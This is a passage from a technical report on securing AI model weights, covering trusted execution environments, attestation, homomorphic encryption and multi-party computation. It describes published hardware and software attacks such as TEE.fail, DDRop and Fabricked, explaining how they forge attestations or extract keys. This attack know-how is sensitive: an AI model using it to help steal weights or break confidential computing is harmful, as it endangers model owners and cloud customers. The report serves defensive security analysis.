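| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient; some can check attestations already | The provider, or a stolen administrator account, can get around the policy |
| A server that the model owner runs | The cloud provider cannot edit the policy | The owner has to build it securely, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over an outside network |
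| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would have to stay on all the time |

RAND's two highest security levels, meant to stop state attackers, effectively require the third option. For especially dangerous models, the paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

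If the owner replaces an approved program because of a flaw, they have to remove the old version's measurement from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, let it obtain the key legitimately, and then exploit the flaw. A debug mode is also dangerous because it lets the host watch the program from outside.

The design covers only a finished model that is answering requests. If the model was trained on ordinary machines, plaintext checkpoints remain there, and a thief can steal them without breaking into the TEE. The owner can destroy those copies after encrypting the final weights, or train inside a TEE instead.

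### What it costs

Chrapek and colleagues, whose work Intel partly funded, ran Meta's Llama2 models with and without protection. On a single Intel processor, SGX slowed them by 4.8–6.2% and TDX by 5.5–10.7%. Up to about half of the TDX slowdown came from running in a virtual machine, which slows the models even without TDX. With two processors, the slowdown was 12–24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX, because the processors encrypt the traffic between them and the protected software placed data in the wrong processor's memory. On one H100 GPU, protection reduced the 7-billion-parameter version's throughput by 4.4–7.5%, with smaller reductions when the GPU handled more text at once.

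Those models are small by today's standards, and faster GPUs have changed where the slowdown occurs. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential-computing company Phala, found that a B300 still calculated at almost full speed, but transfers from the virtual machine to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and small transfers had to wait for one another. Popular AI software normally saves time by running transfers in parallel with calculation, but this no longer works. With default settings, models with 26 to 35 billion parameters produced 13–28% less output under heavy load, while a lightly loaded service produced 1.1% less.

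Much of this loss is avoidable. Turning off one scheduling option recovered 57% of it for one of the models. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the standard method and 8.4 seconds with one that Yin and Wang designed for protected GPUs.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of larger models on a machine with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for another vendor, Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test security.

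| Task | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering, 8 billion parameters, standard software | 1 | 34–39% less output |
| Answering, 72 billion parameters, adapted software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Answering, 229 billion parameters, adapted software | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% less output |
| Training, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 8 | 13% more time per step |
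| Training, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 8 | 24% more time per step |
| Training, 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 8 | 11% more time per step |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each word. The figures for four and eight GPUs apply to fairly long answers. With short answers, the 229-billion-parameter model lost about 14%, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt.

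Protection slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange corrections over encrypted links, and no software change removes that. The slowdown for a frontier developer is probably larger than the table shows, since all these tests used a single machine and large training runs use thousands. In protected mode, a network card cannot read GPU memory directly, so data going to another machine must pass through both main processors and the slow encrypted channel. For H100s, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between machines, compared with 40 without protection. The same limit applies when running any model too large for one eight-GPU machine, such as a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits.

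### What is available in 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out protected virtual machines, and Google and Microsoft offered protected H100 GPUs by 2025. Developers can also use TEEs to put a model on a customer's premises without letting the customer's administrator copy the weights.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a proposed standard for protecting weights on a customer's machines, the Weight Custody Manifest. An OPAQUE executive said it "protects the model from the customer". The model's builder signs a list of conditions that the customer's hardware and software must meet. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes an exchange much like the launch above. A key broker issues a one-time challenge, so that an old attestation can't be reused, and seals the key to the machine that answers correctly.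 The builder can later withdraw access, but a machine that already has the weights in memory might keep running unless its software checks in regularly.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's side in one ordinary program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The 91 published tests also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works, but a builder still has to test the actual machines. The standard is a developer preview, and there is no public evidence yet that a frontier developer relies on it.

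A device without an internet connection cannot request a key from a broker. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues solved this for small image-recognition models in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) by burning a key into the device's fuses, where only its TEE can use it. However, the owner cannot withdraw the key remotely, because it is part of the chip.

### Chips without this protection

elsiejang1, writing around the start of 2026, found that Nvidia's were the only major AI chips whose public documentation described a TEE on the chip itself:

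- **Google's TPUs** have secure start-up and a built-in root of trust, but a Google representative confirmed in October 2025 that they did not support confidential computing.
- **Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia** rely on the isolation that Amazon's servers provide, with no documented memory encryption comparable to Nvidia's protection.
- **AMD's Instinct GPUs** can join a protected virtual machine through an encrypted connection, but have no TEE of their own.

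This affects Anthropic because it trains and runs models on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. A developer in this position could keep its most sensitive weights on Nvidia hardware, but would give up much of its computing capacity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which the main processor's TEE takes exclusive control of an unprotected chip. They call it "not airtight", partly because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

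### What the owner still has to trust

The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities. It is valuable because it reduces the number of people who can read the weights, although several parties still can.

In attestation, Intel or AMD vouches for the virtual machine and Nvidia for the GPU. Anyone who obtains a genuine attestation key, from the manufacturer or from a chip, can sign false statements, and Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whoever made it. Researchers have extracted such keys with physical attacks. RAND says TEEs protecting the most sensitive weights should resist physical attack, and judged in 2024 that the H100's TEE did not.

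Firmware is harder to assess because most of Nvidia's is closed-source. An attestation shows that a GPU is running the version Nvidia approved, but that version may still have a flaw. Nvidia also signs the firmware, publishes the reference measurements and runs the service that reports revoked certificates, so a mistake or break-in at Nvidia could let a compromised GPU pass attestation. The owner's key service must also check signatures carefully, or it could release the key to an impostor.

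The code inside the TEE handles the weights in plaintext, and attestation proves only which code is running. That code may include an operating system, a machine-learning library and many smaller components, and a bug in how any of them reads a prompt could let an attacker take over from inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing everything the model does not need and letting all parties read the source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, which turn the same source code into an identical program every time. Each party can then compile the code and compare the resulting program's measurement with the one in the attestation. Without this check, whoever compiles the program could add code that sends the weights out with the answers, and the hardware would still produce a valid attestation for that version.

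## How have researchers broken the hardware protection?

Since 2025, researchers have broken the TEEs on both Intel and AMD servers, several times with equipment costing less than $1,000. Many of these attacks require a few minutes inside the server and control of its software. The main danger for weights is a false attestation, because the key service then releases the data key and the thief can decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. Intel and AMD say they did not design TEEs to stop physical attacks. That is a fair answer for a developer who trusts whoever guards the building, but many customers use TEEs to avoid relying on that trust.

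### Why server memory encryption has gaps

A server's main memory sits on removable modules, and anyone who opens the case can reach the connections between those modules and the processor. Intel first built SGX for personal computers, and that version's memory encryption protected those connections well. It mixed in a number that changed with every write, so writing the same data twice gave two different ciphertexts. It also kept a tree of check values, with the top stored inside the processor, so that the processor could detect any attempt to put an old value back. Engineers use the term freshness for this second guarantee, that a value read from memory is the latest one written there.

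Intel removed the tree from its server processors because checking freshness would have slowed them too much. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel (2025) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that each extra level of the tree protects eight times as much memory but gives the processor more check values to fetch, which slows it down. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*, the move to servers raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Protecting about 2,000 times as much memory would have taken four more levels.

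Server chips from Intel and AMD now mix the memory address into the encryption, but nothing that changes over time. The same data therefore encrypts differently at two addresses. Writing it again to the same address, however, gives the same ciphertext, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains. If a block of memory only ever holds a 0 or a 1, an observer sees just two ciphertexts there, and identifying one reveals the other. An attacker who can alter memory can also put back an old ciphertext, because it still decrypts correctly.

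Intel documented these gaps before anyone exploited them on servers. In a paper first published in March 2021, Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the server version of SGX has no protection against hardware that alters or replays memory. They also wrote that its encryption guarantees secrecy only against someone who sees the ciphertext once, not against someone who watches it as the data changes.

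Repeated ciphertext reveals less about weights than about keys. AES encrypts weights in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight 16-bit weights. The weights don't change while a model runs, so an observer sees only one ciphertext per block and has nothing to compare it with. The researchers mostly targeted attestation keys, which are short and which the processor uses predictably.

### Four attacks on the memory modules

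Some attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. An early one, which Lee, Jung and colleagues described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), revealed only which memory addresses a program used. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for the equipment. Four newer attacks are far cheaper and do more damage. All of them assume that the attacker controls the host's software and can open the machine once.

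| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | What the interposer does | Missing guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects reads and writes to protected memory | Integrity and freshness |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Records ciphertext | New ciphertext for every write |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | New ciphertext for every write |
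| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Makes writes disappear | Freshness |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and current AI servers use DDR5.

**Battering RAM**, developed at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, letting an attacker reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. Intel and AMD had already added start-up checks for duplicate addresses after the same team's 2024 attack. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during these checks and redirects memory traffic afterwards.

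On Intel machines, this gave the researchers read and write access to SGX-protected memory, as Intel (2025) acknowledges. All SGX programs on a machine share one encryption key, which helped because one program can decrypt ciphertext taken from another. A thief could directly read weights loaded into such a program.

**WireTap**, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. The researchers built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to the few values a piece of memory was likely to hold, and used it to recover an SGX attestation key. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) links both WireTap and Battering RAM to the company's third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, so newer servers appeared safe for a few weeks.

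**TEE.fail** then extended WireTap to DDR5 systems, including those with Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and its Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues could observe only one of a server's 16 memory channels, so they used their control of the operating system to move the data they wanted onto it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an estimate that the attack takes three minutes.

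The signing key leaked while the processor was signing an attestation. To sign, the software picks a secret number and uses it in an elliptic-curve calculation. To save time, it first fills a table with intermediate results, then works through the secret number a few bits at a time, looking up one table entry for each group of bits. With a 16-entry table, each lookup depends on four bits, so a 256-bit secret takes 64 lookups. An observer who saw the ciphertext of every entry when the software wrote the table can recognise which entry it reads back, and so learn the bits behind each lookup. The secret number and the finished signature are enough to calculate the signing key, so the researchers only needed to watch the software sign once.

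A thief with that key can sign a false attestation on any computer. If the attestation contains the measurement of approved software and the thief's own temporary public key, the key service will send a data key that the thief can decrypt. A thief who also has the encrypted weights can then decrypt them without reading any weights from protected memory. Updates do not prevent this, because Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines that Intel's system rated fully up to date.

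Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's attestation without breaking the GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran AI workloads outside any TEE. Software in the protected virtual machine is supposed to confirm that the processor and GPU belong together, but an attacker who can forge the processor's attestation can also replace that software. A model owner who checks both attestations may still send the weights to an unprotected machine.

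### DDRop and its limits

DDRop changes what memory contains, whereas TEE.fail records ciphertext. The DDRop interposer triggers the memory module's own error handling so that the module discards a write, and then hides the error from the processor. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone prevents a new line from being written, the reader finds the old line and cannot tell that it is out of date.

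On Intel TDX, they used this against page tables, which the processor uses to find each virtual machine's data in memory. Intel's trusted software clears a new page table by filling it with empty entries. If those writes disappear, entries the attacker planted beforehand remain. The attacker's virtual machine can then access any location in the server's memory, including other customers' data and TDX's records about each virtual machine.

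The other customers' data is still encrypted under their own keys, so the researchers reached it through TDX's debug setting. Overwriting the encrypted setting makes it decrypt to random noise, which turns debug mode on half the time, so two attempts are enough on average. The hypervisor can then request a plaintext copy of the victim's memory and restore the original setting. The victim keeps running, and its attestation looks the same as before.

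The researchers read a victim's memory and switched on debug mode only under TDX's default setting, logical integrity, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). An optional setting, cryptographic integrity, attaches a tag to memory and prevents one virtual machine from tampering with another's data.

The stricter setting does not prevent DDRop from forging an attestation. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaces its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Both measurements are in memory encrypted under the attacker's own key, so the integrity check passes. The processor then signs the false measurement with its genuine key. This is probably the more useful of the two results for stealing weights, because the thief can request the data key from the key service instead of searching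 a victim's memory.

The interposer does not reach the GPU's own memory, which is inside the GPU's package. But a virtual machine that loads a model holds the data key while it decrypts the weights, and keeps the session keys for its connection to the GPU afterwards. A plaintext copy of the virtual machine's memory taken at the right time would include these keys.

The $159 covers the parts for one interposer when ten are built, but not labour or research. The researchers have released their designs and code, so others can skip most of the research. DDRop also works against Intel's server SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, though De Meulemeester and colleagues describe the forged attestation only for TDX.

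### Breaking AMD's protection from software

Several attacks on AMD chips in 2026 produced similar results without anyone opening the server. *Fabricked* (2026) exploits the fact that AMD lets motherboard makers configure the network inside the chip. When SEV-SNP starts, AMD's security processor has to write its table of memory ownership. The attack misroutes those writes so that they never arrive, but SEV-SNP still reports that the setup succeeded.

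After that, the hypervisor can read and change protected memory and forge attestations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The researchers confirmed the attack on AMD's Zen 5 server chips, and AMD has issued firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) showed a variation in which the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls.

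DDRop and Fabricked exploit the same weakness, though only DDRop needs a circuit board. In both attacks, trusted software writes something important to memory, the write disappears, and the processor cannot detect the loss. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a related problem, in which a hypervisor changes a setting so that the security processor copies out-of-date memory. Both remote attackers and people with access to the building can therefore exploit the lack of a check that memory is up to date.

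*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret seed behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, again using only software. The chip derives its attestation key for each firmware version from this seed. A thief with the seed could sign attestation reports as if the chip were running the newest firmware, so requiring the latest update would not help. The safest response for a key service is to stop accepting Milan chips.

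### Attested connections to the wrong machine

Researchers have also found a weakness in how programs combine attestation with TLS. An ordinary TLS certificate identifies the server to the client. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that two designs send the attestation in place of the certificate. The client can then verify that approved software is running in a genuine TEE, but not whose machine it is running on.

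This allows two attacks. In a diversion attack, the attacker steals an attestation key from any machine in the world and redirects the client's connection to a machine the attacker controls. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, dates the first report of these attacks to February 2025 and cites TEE.fail and WireTap as practical examples. In a relay attack, the attacker connects to the genuine machine, obtains a valid attestation and presents it to the client in a separate connection, so the client encrypts its data for the attacker's machine instead of the genuine one.

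SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI acknowledges that its own product is also vulnerable.

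Vendors of confidential computing dispute the extent of the damage. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw lies in one method of binding attestation to a connection, and that the hardware's root of trust is intact. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the argument is right about relay attacks, which use a genuine attestation from an unbroken chip. The argument offers less reassurance about diversion, which starts with a stolen key.

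Relay attacks threaten prompts and training data more than weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, only the TEE that produced an attestation can decrypt the key service's reply, so an attacker who relays the attestation cannot read the data key. A client that simply sends prompts over an attested connection lacks this protection.

Researchers are working on repairs. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TLSLatch, which attests that the server's temporary key for each connection came from inside the TEE. TLSLatch holds back outgoing data until this check succeeds, and it requires no changes to existing programs.

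### Side channels and flipped bits

Weights can also leak through side channels. *HyperTheft* (2024) showed this for neural networks running in a TEE on a main processor. The attack used the repeated ciphertexts described above, which the hypervisor on AMD's older machines could read without special equipment. As a network calculates, its memory contents change in a pattern that depends on the weights. The researchers trained a second network to turn such a pattern into weights that behaved like the originals. The copies were approximate, and the networks were tiny compared with a modern language model.

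AMD's newer chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading a protected virtual machine's ciphertext. A customer can require it and use the attestation to check that it is on. Ciphertext hiding does not help against an interposer, which reads the ciphertext on its way to the memory module. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 server with this feature.

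Security programmers usually write "constant-time" code, which takes the same time to run whatever the secret is, but this does not solve the problem either. *Obelix* (2025) explains that such code is particularly vulnerable to ciphertext side channels. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from constant-time code on the AMD server.

These attacks don't directly apply to GPUs, which do most of a frontier model's calculation. The better-known threat to GPU memory is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses the same row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed this on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. A single flip can ruin a model. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, and the error spreads through every later layer.

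This is sabotage, which does not in itself give the attacker a copy of the weights. An attacker could steal them if a flipped bit changed the GPU's page tables so that one program could read another's memory. *GPUThor* (2026) demonstrates a newer attack of this kind, also on a workstation card. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different type of memory with error correction switched on, so the result does not show that weights stored on them are exposed. A Rowhammer attacker also has to run code on the same GPU, which is unlikely when a developer has the whole machine to itself.

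### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation for the TEE.fail interposer attack because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD gave the same answer to Battering RAM, another interposer attack. SecurityWeek reports that Intel took a similar position on Battering RAM and urged customers to protect their machines physically. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's statement that no microcode update can change the memory encryption on existing chips.

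AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access. AMD considers this attack out of scope too, but offers firmware updates as an extra precaution. What a company calls out of scope may depend partly on what it can fix cheaply.

The reply is reasonable when an honest operator guards the building. An outside hacker who takes over the hypervisor cannot install an interposer remotely. A technician who can install one may have no control over the hypervisor or the start-up software, since large cloud companies can assign hardware and software work to different people. The technician would then need an accomplice or a stolen administrator account.

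The reply fails if the operator is the adversary, because the operator has both kinds of access. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as realistic routes to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could tamper with memory modules before delivery, or that a government could compel an operator to give access. Many customers bought confidential computing to protect against these situations. Johnson and colleagues at Intel wrote that cloud companies wanted to tell customers "you don't have to trust us", which is hard to reconcile with relying on those companies for physical security.

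Guarding the developer's data centre may not be enough if the key service accepts an attestation from any genuine chip. A thief could buy a server and extract its attestation key at home, out of sight of the data centre's guards, then use that key to request the developer's data key. The thief would still need the encrypted weights, a connection to the key service and the measurement of an approved program.

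### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is for the key service to accept only chips on a list of known machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or asking for proof that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation running the machine vouch for it. This prevents diversion to a machine elsewhere, and *TEE Anchor* argues that it also protects against relays. The list needs updating whenever a processor is replaced, and a developer can no longer rent machines from just anyone. The scheme also offers no protection against the organisation that vouches for the machine.

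Developers need to know whether anyone has opened a machine. They can put servers in locked racks with seals, cameras and sensors, and require two people for every repair. TDX needs at least eight memory modules, so a data centre with 10,000 TDX servers has at least 80,000 modules to inspect. These measures slow repairs, and a sensor that erases keys when a door opens will occasionally shut down a working machine. The measures deter a dishonest technician, but a dishonest operator controls the cameras and can replace the seals.

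| Remedy | Helps against | Does not stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX's cryptographic integrity | Reading another virtual machine's memory with DDRop | DDRop's forged attestations; recording ciphertext | Storing and checking tags |
| List of approved chips, or proof of location | Attestation keys stolen from machines elsewhere | Tampering by the approved operator | Upkeep; less choice of machines |
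| Tamper-evident racks | Secret visits by technicians | An operator that controls the racks; modules altered before delivery | Staff, inspections and slower repairs |
| Fresh encryption with replay protection | Dictionaries of ciphertext; old data put back | Flaws in firmware; attacks inside the chip | New hardware, more memory traffic |

Fresh encryption would remove the underlying weakness, but tags alone do not provide it, because an old block of memory and its old tag still pass the check, as with encrypted files. The processor also needs an up-to-date record of which version belongs there, and keeping that record caused the original tree's high overhead. *SecDDR* (2022) gives the example of an 8-byte tag on a 64-byte block, which already adds an eighth to the storage before any such record is kept.

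Four years before DDRop, *SecDDR* described an attack that leaves stale data in memory. It proposed protecting the connection between the processor and the memory module, which would avoid the tree but require new memory modules as well as new processors. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for better hardware unrealistic. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. That would end the use of one shared key for all protected programs, but today's TDX also lacks freshness.

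## Can a model run on encrypted weights, or be made useless without a secret part?

A computer can run a language model on encrypted data, but thousands of times more slowly than usual, and conventional tests have only reached about 13 billion parameters. Most of these systems hide the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server, so they do little to prevent weight theft. Other schemes need less computation because they only hide a small essential part of the model or scramble its layout. Some add almost none, but the evidence for their security comes from tests against known attacks. In one such test, retraining on a thousand images fully restored a protected model.

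### Calculating on ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Most researchers who apply it to language models use a scheme called CKKS. In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 1,000, the secret key is 7, and the user multiplies each number by ten before encrypting it, which leaves room for a small error.

To encrypt 3, the user picks a random number, here 52, and calculates 30 + 1 − 52 × 7 = −333, which is 667 modulo 1,000. The 1 is a deliberate random error, called noise. The ciphertext is the pair (52, 667). To encrypt 5, the user picks 90 and gets (90, 421) in the same way. The server can then work on the pairs:

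- **Adding.** The server adds the pairs and gets (142, 88). The user decrypts by multiplying the first number by 7 and adding the second, which gives 1,082, or 82 modulo 1,000. Rounded to the nearest ten and divided by ten, that is 8.
- **Multiplying by a weight of 4.** The server multiplies both halves of the first pair by 4 and gets (208, 668). This decrypts to 124, which rounds to 12.

Anyone running the server can read the weight, but not the 3, the 5 or the results. Without the noise, anyone who knew one plaintext could work out the key by simple algebra. With noise and much longer lists of numbers, finding the key becomes a lattice problem, from the same family that ML-KEM relies on for its security.

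Ciphertexts are large. *Cachemir* (2026) uses settings that pack 32,768 values into one ciphertext of up to 29 megabytes. The same values take 64 kilobytes unencrypted at 16 bits each.

### Why the non-linear steps are expensive

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, alternates matrix multiplications with non-linear steps. Softmax turns scores into proportions using exponentials and division, normalisation divides by a square root, and an activation function shrinks negative values. Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues (2026) explain that CKKS offers only addition, multiplication and moving values between positions, so programmers have to approximate everything else.

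They usually do so with polynomials. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 approximates the exponential of x. At x = 1 it gives 2.67 instead of 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148. Language models occasionally produce very large values, so the polynomial needs many more terms to cover a wide range. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces these outliers by adding special tokens before the prompt and rotating the model's internal coordinates.

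Each multiplication also shrinks the ciphertext's modulus. In the toy version, 3 and 2 become 30 and 20. Their product is 600, which is 6 scaled by 100 instead of by 10. The server divides by 10 to correct the scale, but this also reduces the modulus from 1,000 to 100. After a few multiplications the modulus is too small for another, and the server has to run a slow procedure called bootstrapping to restore the ciphertext.

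In *Cerium* (2025), processing a 128-token prompt with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 5,890 bootstraps. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of about 19 milliseconds per bootstrap on one H100. At that speed, 5,890 in a row would take nearly two minutes.

### The fastest homomorphic results

In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 CKKS systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most tests measure a single pass through the model. To continue the text, the user must decrypt the result, choose the next token, encrypt it and send it back. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) avoid this by choosing each token on the server under encryption, but they used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) introduces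 Themis, one of the newest systems.

| System | Parameters | What it timed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | 8 billion | First token after a 128-token prompt | 241 s on one B200; 43 s on eight |
| Park and colleagues | 7 billion | Each new token after a 4,096-token prompt, with only the last 128 tokens encrypted | 33 s on eight RTX 4090s |
| Themis | 8 billion | One pass over 128 tokens | 366 s on one H100 |
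| You and colleagues | 8 billion | One pass over 128 encrypted tokens | 85 s on one RTX PRO 6000; 22 s on eight |
| Kanpak and Unat | 124 million | Each new token, chosen on the server | 544 s on one H100 |

A single B200 produces the first token in 0.02 seconds without encryption, so *Cerium* is about 12,000 times slower on the same hardware. Progress is quick, but these models are still tiny compared with frontier models, and Kanpak and Unat's system would take 15 hours to produce a 100-token answer.

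### The weights are usually readable

Privacy-preserving inference protects the user's prompt. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user holds a private input, the server holds the weights, and neither should learn the other's secret. An intruder on that server can still copy the weights as easily as from an ordinary server.

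Developers can make these systems faster by leaving the weights unencrypted. A server can convert readable weights into a convenient form in advance, which in *AEGIS* (2026) cut the time for one step of a small model from 354 to 270 seconds. Multiplying two ciphertexts also takes far more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a readable number. In the toy version, multiplying two pairs gives a three-part result, and the server needs extra key material and another slow step to turn it back into a pair.

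Encrypting the weights as well would protect them from a cloud operator. But at *Cachemir*'s settings, 8 billion weights could take up to 7 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes unencrypted. Someone also has to decrypt the answers, and in the simplest arrangement the same key decrypts the weights, so the developer would have to decrypt every answer itself or split the key between several holders. *Felid* (2026), which covers fine-tuning on encrypted data, multiplies by encrypted weights only in the classification head, a small part at the end of the model.

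### Splitting a weight between two servers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits each number between several machines, so that no single machine has to be trusted with it. Suppose a weight is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The owner gives the first server a random number, 62, and the second server 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Neither server can learn anything about the weight from its own number, because that number would be equally likely for any weight.

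To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3 and keeps the last two digits. The first server gets 186, which becomes 86, and the second gets 135, which becomes 35. These add up to 121, and the last two digits give the right answer, 21. The servers do not have to exchange any messages until the end.

If the input is secret too, they do. Suppose the servers also hold shares of the input, and a helper has given them shares of two random numbers, 20 and 41, and of their product, which is 20 modulo 100:

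1. The servers reveal the weight minus the first random number (7 − 20, or 87) and the input minus the second (3 − 41, or 62). Both results look random.
2. They calculate 87 × 62 + 87 × 41 + 62 × 20 + 20. The first term is public, and each server can work out its share of the others alone.
3. The total is 10,221, which leaves 21.

Each such multiplication uses up one set of random numbers. Non-linear steps take more work, because an activation function depends on whether a number is negative, and no server can work that out from its own share. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) reports the resulting traffic for a small drug-discovery model. Each server sent 41.5 megabytes per prediction when the drug, the protein and the weights were all secret. Keeping only the drug secret, and redesigning the model to suit, cut this to 0.5 megabytes.

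### What MPC costs for language models

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems published since 2022. Since 2024, the largest model used in a conventional test has had 13 billion parameters. One later system reached 70 billion, but it encrypts only part of the model's computation. The paper also estimated the resources the leading protocols would need at 70 billion parameters.

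| Protocol | Published result | Estimate for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023), three servers | 7 billion: 164 s and 2.1 GB per token | 27 minutes and 21 GB per token |
| BumbleBee (2025), two parties | 7 billion: 832 s and 5.6 GB per token | 2.3 hours and 18 GB per token |
| SIGMA (2024), two parties and a helper | 13 billion: 38 s and 19 GB per pass, plus 419 GB of prepared keys | 115 s and 58 GB per pass, plus 1.4 TB of keys |

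These figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. Das and colleagues found only one pair of systems, out of 1,891 possible pairs, that shared enough assumptions for a direct comparison. For instance, PUMA's 164 seconds is the extra time for a second token, while *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token.

Even so, by these estimates the method is too slow for ordinary use. At 27 minutes per token, a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. Faster processors would not solve the problem, because at 100 megabits per second the traffic between servers alone would take at least 24 minutes per token. To generate seven tokens, the servers would exchange 140 gigabytes of data, as much as the weights occupy.

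### Which MPC systems protect weights from a thief

Das and colleagues record 49 of the 62 systems as protecting both the input and the model, but protecting the model here means hiding its weights from the customer. In a typical two-party system, the developer's own server still holds the weights in readable form, so the protocol doesn't protect them from an intruder there. It could help a developer serve a customer without installing the model on the customer's machines, though an ordinary online service already does that.

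In a protocol with several computing servers, the owner splits the weights into shares before sending them out, so an intruder on one server gets only random numbers. This is the closest MPC comes to solving the theft problem, but it depends on the servers not colluding. As with storage nodes, one administrator account or one software flaw could give an intruder access to all of them.

The proofs usually also assume that every server follows the protocol and that an attacker can at most study the data a server handles. Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems make this assumption and only four remain secure if a server breaks the protocol. An intruder who has taken over a server can make it send any message.

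### Keeping a small part in secure hardware

Because full protection is slow, some researchers protect only the parts of a model that seem most important. SOTER and ShadowNet, two early schemes for small models on phones and similar devices, hide important layers in secure hardware and run the rest on an ordinary processor.

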